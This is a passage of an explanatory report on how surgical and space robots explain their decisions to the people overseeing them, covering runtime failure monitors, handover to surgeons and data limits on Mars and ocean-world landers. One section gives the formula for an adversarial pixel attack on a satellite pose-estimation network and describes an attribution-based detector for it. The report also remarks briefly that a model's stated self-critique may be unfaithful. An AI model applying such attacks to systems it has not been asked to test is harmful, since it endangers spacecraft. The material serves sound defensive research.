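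The planner also makes mistakes. It chose the right next step 97% of the time, set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time, and picked the right correction, out of 18 kinds, only 70% of the time. In five minutes it would issue 100 sets of instructions, of which about three would name the wrong step and five would have the wrong flag. Many of these errors are probably harmless because the planner can try again three seconds later. But if corrections failed independently 30% of the time, three in a row would fail in less than 3% of cases, so a third consecutive failure would be a sensible point for the robot to stop and hand over.

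The instruction states a decision but not the reason for it. "Place second clip on left tube" doesn't show which tube the movement model has picked out, how close to the main bile duct the clip will go, or why that tube is safe to clip. The planner also doesn't receive the wrist cameras' images, so the movement model can react to something that the planner couldn't have included in the instruction. While the flag is on, the movement model receives only the correction, so a screen that kept showing the task would display an instruction that the arm wasn't following.

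### Learned surgery on live animals

No live-animal trial of SRT-H appears to have been published, though other autonomous robots have operated on live animals. STAR, an earlier Johns Hopkins robot, operated on a live pig in 2022, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) used a learned policy instead in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. They recorded surgeons' hand-held instruments during operations on four live rabbits, trained the policy on 849 demonstrations from these recordings, and used it to remove the appendix from other rabbits.

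In three of four rabbits, the policy grasped and lifted the appendix and cut it with an electrically heated instrument. The whole sequence took 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a limit on the robot's joints stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

The operation had four phases, and the surgeon pressed a key to set the current one because the software could not identify it reliably. The software's estimate matched the surgeon's choice 24.6% of the time, about what random guessing among four phases would achieve. Displaying that estimate would have misinformed the surgeon, and using it in place of the correct phase cut the success rate in simulated operations from 81% to 25%.

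### What the surgeon needs before, during and after a step

Before a step, the surgeon needs to know which structure the robot has identified, how certain the identification is, and what the robot will do next. During the step, the surgeon needs a warning if something goes wrong and a clear point at which control returns. Neither system provides all of this:

| What the surgeon needs | SRT-H | Rabbit appendix policy |
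|---|---|---|
| The structure it will hold or cut | A name, such as "left tube", without an outline | No output names it |
| How certain it is | Only a yes-or-no flag for corrections | Only a check of the instruments' starting positions |
| What it will do next | The next instruction, renewed every three seconds | The phase that the surgeon has set |
| When it will hand back control | At planned pauses for clips and tools | When the surgeon takes over or a fixed limit stops the arm |

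The starting check in the rabbit trial compared six measurements with the range in the training demonstrations. All six were in range for the first rabbit, but only four were for each of the other two, and the policy succeeded anyway. So a surgeon couldn't tell from a reading outside the range how likely the robot was to fail.

The rabbit policy could in principle show its planned path. It plans 16 small movements, carries out three and then plans again. At five movements a second, a display could show about three seconds of motion, but only the first 0.6 seconds would be fixed. That is too short for a surgeon to assess a cut, so the robot would have to pause before cutting and then follow the path it had shown.

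An outline of the anatomy is easier to provide. Mastari (2026), in *Auditable medical AI in surgery*, cites a vision system that marks the structures around the gallbladder and assesses whether the surgeon has exposed them well enough to clip safely. But an outline from a separate model wouldn't show which tube SRT-H's movement model had picked. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a camera-control system whose decisions are easier to follow. The system identifies the tissues, the instruments' actions and the stage of the operation, then chooses the view using what the paper calls "transparent action selection logic". It worked throughout complete operations in live trials, although surgeons can correct a poor camera view much more easily than a bad cut.

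Robots for bone and brain surgery have to match the surgeon's plan, drawn on a scan, to the patient's body. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, report that current robots typically carry out the plan without checking this match independently. One automatic check failed in more than 6% of cases. People who checked the match by eye did better than chance, but not well enough to be relied on. Researchers have developed displays that show how certain the match is at each point, but Cho and colleagues describe explainable AI and uncertainty estimates for surgical decisions as largely conceptual in current robots. At present, surgeons usually have to enter an AI's suggestion into the robot themselves, which gives them a chance to reject it.

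After a step, the surgeon needs a record of what the robot identified, what instruction it followed and whether anyone overrode it. Mastari proposes linking the entries so that each contains a code calculated from the previous entry, which would expose later changes. The proposal is untested, and Mastari runs a company that developed such specifications. Engineers would also want to rerun the step, but they cannot undo a cut to a duct. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tests SRT-H in generated video instead, which could eventually allow such reruns. The generated scenes sometimes break the laws of physics, so rerunning a surgical step this way would provide weaker evidence than rerunning a car's recorded drive.

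### Alarms and handing back control

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, built a runtime monitor that detects trouble from the result of each movement. The monitor learns from successful demonstrations what the camera normally shows after a given movement, then scores how unusual the actual image is. They found that the obvious method, measuring how uncertain the policy is, works badly.

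To set the alarm threshold, the team took the highest score from each of 19 successful runs and used the highest of those. If a new successful run is like the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most

$$\frac{1}{19+1} = 5\%$$

The team tested the monitor on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. The four tasks included picking up a needle in a simulator and pulling back artificial tissue with a real da Vinci research robot.

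| Method | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| New monitor, camera on the robot's wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| New monitor, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
| Disagreement among three trained policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| General vision-language model, wrist camera | 17.8% | 16.2% |

Disagreement between three policies is a weak signal of failure, partly because all three can choose the same wrong movement. In 20 failures where a needle slipped in the gripper, disagreement revealed none, while the wrist-camera monitor detected all of them. A surgeon relying only on the policies' agreement would have been falsely reassured.

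The gap between the cameras is a serious obstacle, because wrist cameras are often impractical inside a patient. The researchers also caused most of the failures themselves, and the wrist-camera monitor detected 98.7% of those but only 87.8% of the failures that arose naturally.

False alarms also add up. If an operation had 17 steps and each had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would interrupt $1 - 0.975^{17} \approx 35\%$ of operations in which nothing was wrong. On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after a failure began. In that time, an instrument would travel about 2 millimetres at 2 millimetres per second and about 2 centimetres at 20 millimetres per second. The alarm doesn't identify the problem, so a surgeon taking over the stopped robot would still have to find out what went wrong.

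It is better to hand over before the movement. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) describes a robot that checks whether the surgeon's request is clear enough to act on. It gives each request an ambiguity score and compares this with the scores of 120 earlier examples, some clear and some ambiguous. For each group of $n$ examples, it calculates

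$$p = \frac{(\text{number with a score at least as high}) + 1}{n + 1}$$

Suppose there are 60 examples in each group, and two clear examples and 40 ambiguous ones score at least as high as a new request. The values are $3/61 \approx 0.05$ for "clear" and $41/61 \approx 0.67$ for "ambiguous", so the robot should wait and ask the surgeon which structure to hold. This deals with unclear requests, but if the robot has misidentified the cystic duct, it can still clip the wrong structure when the surgeon clearly asks it to clip the duct.

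Another approach is to shift control gradually. The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes how STAR blends the surgeon's control with its own according to how certain it is. This is sensible if STAR's certainty is reliable, but the results from Huang and colleagues are a reason to test that reliability first.

### What a patient can be told

Informed consent doesn't require a patient to understand how a treatment works. Since 2015, British law has required doctors to tell patients about reasonable alternatives and the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Many American states apply a similar test. Surgeons can't fully explain their own skill, such as how they sense that tissue is about to tear.

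A hospital planning the first human trial of a system like SRT-H could therefore tell a patient something like this:

> A robot will place the clips and cut the duct. It learned from recordings of people operating. It has done this on eight gallbladders removed from pigs, and nobody took over during those tests. It has never done it on a person, so we don't know how often it would fail. Your surgeon will watch and can take over. If the robot makes a mistake, we may not be able to find out why. Your surgeon can also do the whole operation without the robot.

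A patient could reasonably accept or refuse on this basis. The weakest sentence is the one about the surgeon watching, because it suggests that the surgeon can catch a mistake. The surgeon can't do that if the screen only shows which tube the robot will clip once the clip is closing. The surgeon needs to know which tube before the clip starts to close, partly so that what the patient is told about supervision is true.

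Performance figures can mislead patients too. When Yee and colleagues retrained more of their policy's vision network, the policy matched the surgeons' recorded movements more closely. But an instrument strayed dangerously from its entry point in 69% of simulated operations, up from 6%. A hospital could truthfully tell patients that the less safe version moved more like an expert surgeon.

### Whether the comparison with drugs carries over

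Alex John London's comparison with drugs such as aspirin supports using an opaque surgical robot if a large trial shows that patients do better with it, but no autonomous surgical policy has such evidence yet.

The comparison with aspirin is weaker once the operation has begun, because a surgeon can stop a robot before it closes a clip, whereas a doctor can't see what a tablet is about to do in a particular artery and prevent it. American surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year. Suppose robots did all of these operations and chose the wrong duct in one of every 1,000. If surgeons caught half of these errors from the ordinary video, 350 patients a year would have the wrong duct clipped. If an outline of the robot's target helped surgeons catch 80%, the number would fall to 140. Evidence that the robot was safe on average would therefore not be a good reason to omit the outline.

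General anaesthesia is a closer comparison than aspirin. Scientists still don't fully understand how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, but anaesthetists use them safely because they continuously monitor the patient's breathing and blood pressure and can adjust the dose. By the same reasoning, a surgeon may not need to know how a network recognises a duct, as long as the surgeon can see which duct it has recognised and has time to stop the robot.

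### What American and European regulators ask

Regulators in both places mostly ask for information about the device as a whole. Cho and colleagues report that the FDA has begun requiring transparency and human oversight for medical devices that use AI. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding principles that call for clear information about a device's purpose, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. A manufacturer could follow them while using an opaque policy, as long as it described the policy's tests and limits. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 similarly recommends describing a model's inputs, outputs, training data and known weaknesses.

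In the EU, the Medical Devices Regulation already requires instructions that cover a device's performance and remaining risks. The EU AI Act will add further requirements once its postponed duties apply. Article 14, on human oversight, is the most relevant to a surgeon during an operation. It requires a design that lets the people in charge understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Mastari notes that the Act doesn't prescribe a technical design for meeting these duties.

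SRT-H would already meet part of Article 14, because a surgeon could stop it and read its instructions. Whether the surgeon could interpret its output correctly depends on what counts as the output. An instruction such as "Place second clip on left tube" is easy to understand, but it is the clip applier's movement that affects the patient, and the surgeon cannot check the target of that movement until the arm begins to move.

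## What space robots can tell their operators

A surgeon can stop a robot before it closes a clip, but signals to Mars take minutes, so operators on Earth mostly use explanations to choose the next command or repair the software. They also receive far less data than a robotaxi's engineers do. When a robot can't send most of what it collects, its operators need some account of what it left out.

### What an explanation costs in data

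The problem is worst on ocean worlds, moons such as Saturn's Enceladus that have liquid water under their ice. A mission there may be able to send back only 75 megabytes of science and engineering data in total, according to Mandrake in *Model Interpretability as Key Trust Element for Onboard Science Autonomy*, and a minute of phone video can take up that much.

*Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (Wronkiewicz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor (OWLS), a prototype set of instruments that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built for such a mission. One of its microscopes films a water sample for 20 seconds, producing 1,258 megabytes of video. The table compares the size of that video with the sizes of several kinds of evidence a lander could send to support a decision. The sizes are calculated at one byte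 per pixel or character and six bytes per recorded particle position.

| What the lander sends | Size | How many would use up 75 MB |
|---|---|---|
| The raw 20-second video | 1,258 MB | One is already 17 times too large |
| One full frame of the video | 4.2 MB | 17 |
| A heat map of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | 1.0 MB | 71 |
| A cropped picture of one particle, 50 by 50 pixels | 2.5 kB | 30,000 |
| One particle's path through 300 frames | 1.8 kB | About 42,000 |
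| A sentence of 100 characters | 0.1 kB | 750,000 |

If operators set aside 5% of the downlink for explanations, they could receive three heat maps or about 2,000 particle paths over the whole mission. Sentences take up by far the least data, but the tests on driving models showed that they are the hardest to check. A particle's path and a few cropped images let a scientist judge whether it was swimming.

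A faster radio would only partly ease the limit on how much data a lander can send. Wronkiewicz and colleagues give planned transmission rates of 34 and 48 kilobits per second for two proposed landers, on Enceladus and Jupiter's moon Europa. At those rates, sending 75 megabytes would take between three and a half and five hours. The data budget is therefore small partly because a lander has limited power and has to share NASA's overbooked antennas with other missions.

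### What Perseverance decides for itself

NASA's Perseverance rover can send much more than that, and it makes several kinds of decisions without waiting for Earth. A program called AEGIS chooses rocks for the rover's laser instrument to analyse. It finds closed outlines in a camera image and ranks the rocks by properties scientists selected, such as size and brightness. On the older Curiosity rover, according to Wronkiewicz and colleagues, AEGIS raised the laser's output from 256 to 327 collections per Martian day, mostly by using time when the rover would have been idle.

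Perseverance steers with AutoNav, which photographs the ground as the rover drives, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and plots a course between waypoints that people on Earth choose. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that the rover had used AutoNav for more than 90% of its 45 kilometres by October 2026. JPL describes measurement and mapping and doesn't mention a trained network.

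Since 5 October 2023 a third program, the Onboard Planner, has decided when the rover does each task. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) calls it artificial intelligence, as many people would. The planner is autonomous, but it is a scheduler that engineers wrote by hand, and no part of it is a learned policy. People in this field use such terms loosely, which is why *Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise* (Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues, 2025) sets out to separate AI from autonomy.

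The planner builds the day's schedule by placing tasks in order of importance, and it never moves one it has already placed. It has to allow for the battery, the time needed to warm up motors, and the rover's sleep periods. When a task ends early or fails, the planner builds a new schedule. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had run the rover for over 700 Martian days and carried out more than 12,000 tasks.

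If the planner drops a photograph that a scientist asked for, the scientist may want to know why it dropped that one rather than another. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, explain that the planner revises its schedule about 16 times a day, and up to 55, with many steps each time, so sending every step to Earth would use too much of the downlink. The rover instead sends a snapshot of the schedule with its initial and final conditions. Engineers on Earth then run the same scheduling code from the same starting conditions to get a full trace. They could also change one thing, such as how long the morning's drive took, to see whether the photograph would have stayed in the schedule.

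This is probably the best explanation any robot in space can give at present, and it needs very little data. It works because the code is readable and its inputs are compact. To rerun a neural network that works from images, engineers would need the exact images, at several megabytes each, and would still have to do counterfactual tests.

JPL relied on testing and mathematical analysis, as well as traces, to trust Perseverance's planner. Work on the planner began in 2016 and formal testing began in 2021. The team showed mathematically that the scheduler always finishes its calculation, and the testers had about 500 days of real Martian plans to convert into test cases. The planner is therefore good evidence that testing justifies trust, although the testers could read the code whenever a test failed.

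### Two drives planned by a language model

In December 2025, JPL let a learned model choose waypoints for the Perseverance rover. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how engineers used Claude, an Anthropic model that can analyse images as well as text. Claude ran on Earth, where it used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later, together about 1% of the distance it had covered by October 2026.

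Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route. On Mars, the rover still compared possible paths between the waypoints by itself.

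The two accounts differ on how much people contributed. JPL says the model created the route "without the input of human route planners" and used the same imagery and data that those planners rely on. Anthropic says the model had not seen the pictures taken from the ground. These showed the rover's drivers the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic has no obvious reason to invent a correction to its own model's work, so its account is probably more complete.

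The correction matters because sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did Spirit in 2009. A simulation can only include sand that is marked on its map, and here people with better pictures improved the plan.

Neither account includes the model's reasons for its route, but the engineers hardly needed them, because an experienced driver can compare a route on a map with the terrain before the drive. Anthropic says the model also criticised and revised its own waypoints. This may have improved them, but a model's criticism of its own work is also stated reasoning and could be just as unfaithful. Without the checks, two successful drives would be weak evidence that the planner is reliable, since a planner that failed 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding twice.

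### Accounting for what the robot leaves behind

A robot's choice of which data to send is harder to check, because people on Earth can't compare the data they received with the data they didn't. JPL worked on this problem with the Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation that had written a framework for trusted AI. The corporation aims to break trust down into attributes engineers can measure and test.

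Mandrake, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Space Applications of a Trusted AI Framework*, applied the framework to OWLS and to MAARS, a set of learned programs meant to make rovers safer and more productive. Ono, Atha and colleagues (2020), in *MAARS*, say MAARS has two aims, doing science during drives and planning paths that account for risk and resources, and they tested the programs with a rover on Earth. To find out what trust would require, Mandrake and colleagues interviewed JPL staff responsible for developing autonomous software. Developers know why missions reject such software, but they aren't the scientists who would have to accept a discovery based on the software's report, so the interviews cover only part of what is needed for trust.

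The OWLS team drew on this work when it wrote its requirements. The software has to summarise each observation in several overlapping ways based on different assumptions, and attach some of the raw data and an estimate of uncertainty. It also has to give operators enough information to notice when the software needs new settings. Operators' requests for particular observations go to the front of the queue.

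One OWLS program looks for particles that swim. It follows each particle from frame to frame and calculates 23 named properties of its path, such as its average speed and how much it winds. A trained classifier uses these to estimate the probability $P_i$ that particle $i$ is moving under its own power. The program then scores the whole video from the five best paths, where $T_i$ is the number of frames in which the particle appears and $n$ is the number of frames in the video:

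$$U = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} P_i T_i}{5n}$$

Suppose a 300-frame video shows one organism for 200 frames and four drifting specks throughout. The classifier gives the organism a 0.9 probability of being alive and each speck 0.05, so the video scores $(180 + 4 \times 15)/1500 = 0.16$. Another video contains no life, but the classifier is unsure about five specks and gives each 0.3 for all 300 frames. That video scores 0.30 and would take priority over the first. The team accepted this weakness because it assumed that a sample with life in it would contain more than one organism.

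The software then lowers the score of any video that resembles those already sent. At full strength, this discount multiplies $U$ by one minus the similarity. If the lifeless video is 90% similar to one already sent, its score falls to 0.03. If the organism's video is only 10% similar, its score falls only to 0.144, so it ranks higher. Scientists can change the strength of the discount, override a score or reserve space for a particular instrument. The lander keeps the low-ranked observations in case anyone asks for them.

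The paths make these decisions unusually easy to check. Engineers on Earth can recalculate all 23 properties from a path of about two kilobytes, rerun the classifier and see which property changed its answer. The team chose older kinds of model, such as sets of decision trees, partly because they needed something interpretable and partly because spacecraft computers are slow. Large sets of trees are also hard to interpret, but here each input is a named property.

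The team took the instruments to Mono Lake, a very salty lake in California. Several hours of video from one microscope showed only two organisms clearly swimming, for 12 seconds in total, and the scientists found both within about ten minutes of looking through the software's summaries. On the first day, the software reported that the water held too many particles for it to follow reliably, so the scientists diluted a sample on the fourth day, though an instrument fault spoiled that recording. This is one of the few cases in which a robot's report of its limits changed what people did. However, the team was judging its own software, and nobody watched all the video to count what the software had missed.

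### Detecting manipulated images

A spacecraft approaching a satellite has to know where the satellite is and which way it is facing. The European Space Agency (ESA) has funded research on neural networks that work this out from camera images. *Trust Through Explainability Of AI Based Space Software* (Song and Aouf, 2021) describes a project that studied ways to explain AI used for approaching satellites, detecting craters and landing. ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024) summarises the results of a later project, which used explanations to detect attacks.

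Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, trained a network on computer-generated pictures of a satellite at distances of 60 to 10 metres. On test pictures, its position was wrong by about half a metre on average and its angle by 0.68 degrees. They then attacked it by changing every pixel slightly:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

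Here $x$ is the image and $L$ is the network's error. The attack brightens or darkens each pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, whichever increases the error. An attacker needs the network's weights to calculate this, so keeping them secret would offer some protection. In simulated approaches, attacks on 15 or more images in a row, starting within 30 metres of the satellite, usually made the spacecraft miss its target position.

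To detect the attacks, the team used SHAP, an attribution method that calculates how much each input contributes to the difference between a network's output and its average output. Scoring every pixel would have taken too long, so they scored 1,000 values from a late layer of the network. Each value gets a score for each of the network's nine outputs, three for position and six for rotation, which makes 9,000 scores per image. A second network takes these scores and returns "attack" or "no attack".

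| Test | Share of results that were correct |
|---|---|
| Simulated approach, $\epsilon$ of 0.05 or more | At least 99.9% |
| Simulated approach, $\epsilon$ of 0.01 | 97% to 99% |
| Camera images of a model satellite, altered by computer | 96.3% |
| Model satellite with the pattern projected onto it | 80% |

In simulation, the detector did worst against the weakest attacks, which is reassuring because those never made the spacecraft miss. The fall to 80% is more worrying, since projecting a pattern onto a real object is closer to what an attacker without access to the spacecraft's computer could do. Even an accuracy of 96.3% would mean about 93 wrong results in an approach with 2,500 images, and if many of these were false alarms, the spacecraft would have trouble reaching its target.

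The 9,000 scores go from one network to another, and the operator gets only a yes or no, so no person receives an explanation. Sending the scores to Earth wouldn't help much. At four bytes each, they would take up 90 megabytes for one approach, more than Mandrake's entire data budget for an ocean world, and few people could interpret them. It is also unclear whether the attribution was necessary. A fair test would give the second network the 1,000 internal values directly and see whether it did as well, but ESA's summary reports no such comparison.

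The project also used reinforcement learning to train networks to land on Mars. All 300 simulated landings without an attack succeeded, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. The better of two attack detectors was right 97.9% of the time when an attack lasted until touchdown. Its accuracy fell to 92.9% when the attack stopped early and left the lander somewhere unfamiliar, because it then had to distinguish manipulated images from merely strange ones. ESA acknowledges that the project did not thoroughly examine what the spacecraft should do after an alarm. A spacecraft near a satellite can usually back away, but a lander close to the ground cannot.

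### Explaining faults on board

Spacecraft already monitor themselves for faults, usually by comparing readings with fixed limits. If a battery gets hotter than its limit, the log records the battery and the limit, so an operator knows where to start investigating. A learned detector could catch subtler problems, such as a temperature that is within its limit but odd for a battery in shadow. Its alarm would be less useful if it showed only that something was unusual.

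*Beyond the Black Box* (Manovi, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explainable detector that works with the conventional system for finding and recovering from faults, without needing much more computing power. One sensible design would have the learned part name the few readings that looked wrong and ordinary code choose the response. Naming three sensors with a score for each would take about ten bytes, so limited bandwidth is not a good reason to leave the explanation out. Engineers could test whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it names the right sensors, by running the detector on recorded data with known faults.

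### Whether learned software must be interpretable to fly

Mandrake holds that interpretability must be a primary requirement for onboard science software, because scientists won't otherwise trust it. Space agencies have mostly instead managed the risk by giving learned software tasks in which a mistake does little damage. The European satellite PhiSat-1, launched in 2020, carried a neural network to filter out cloudy pictures. If the network threw away a clear one, another satellite could photograph the same place later. An error in the language model's Mars route would also have been harmless, as long as somebody noticed it before the commands went out.

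| Software | Learned? | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, AutoNav and the Onboard Planner | No | On Mars |
| Language model choosing waypoints | Yes | On Earth, for two drives on Mars |
| PhiSat-1's cloud filter | Yes | In Earth orbit |
| MAARS | Yes | On a test rover on Earth |
| OWLS | Partly | At Mono Lake and in the laboratory |
| ESA's network for approaching satellites | Yes | In simulation and with a model satellite |
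| ESA's Mars landing networks | Yes | In simulation |

The record fits the cautious practice better than Mandrake's condition, since Perseverance followed a language model's route without anyone having to read the model's weights first. Petrucci (2025), of the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space, notes that no standards for validating safety-critical AI in space are universally accepted. Amini, Ono and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting a Trusted AI Framework to Space Mission Autonomy*, suggest that the trust required should depend on how critical the software is to the mission and who has a stake in it. That is more reasonable than one rule for everything.

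In some tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, a learned system gets only one attempt and its mistakes can't be made harmless. The competitive results for learned landing guidance that Wang (2025) cites in *Space AI* all come from simulations. For such tasks, a runtime monitor may be more useful than an explanation. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (Bell, Hammack and colleagues, 2025) describes an American programme that identifies opaqueness as a barrier to trust and combines learned control of several satellites with safeguards that work during operation.

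Mandrake's argument is strongest for software that decides what to send. If the software wrongly holds back a video, the lander still has it, but nobody will ask for it without some reason to suspect that it matters. Operators would notice a crash, but if the software missed an organism, the mission would look like a success that found nothing. Wronkiewicz and colleagues treat false alarms as harmless until they displace real evidence from a transmission, at which point they treat the harm as "effectively" infinite.

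Operators could look for such mistakes without understanding the software by having the lander send summaries of randomly chosen observations that it had ranked low. Sending 29 summaries of 100 kilobytes each would use about 4% of the 75 megabytes. If 10% of the low-ranked observations contained something swimming, the summaries would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but if only one in 1,000 did, the chance would be 3%. To find evidence that rare, scientists have to know what the software counts as swimming, so they can request the videos it is likely to get wrong.
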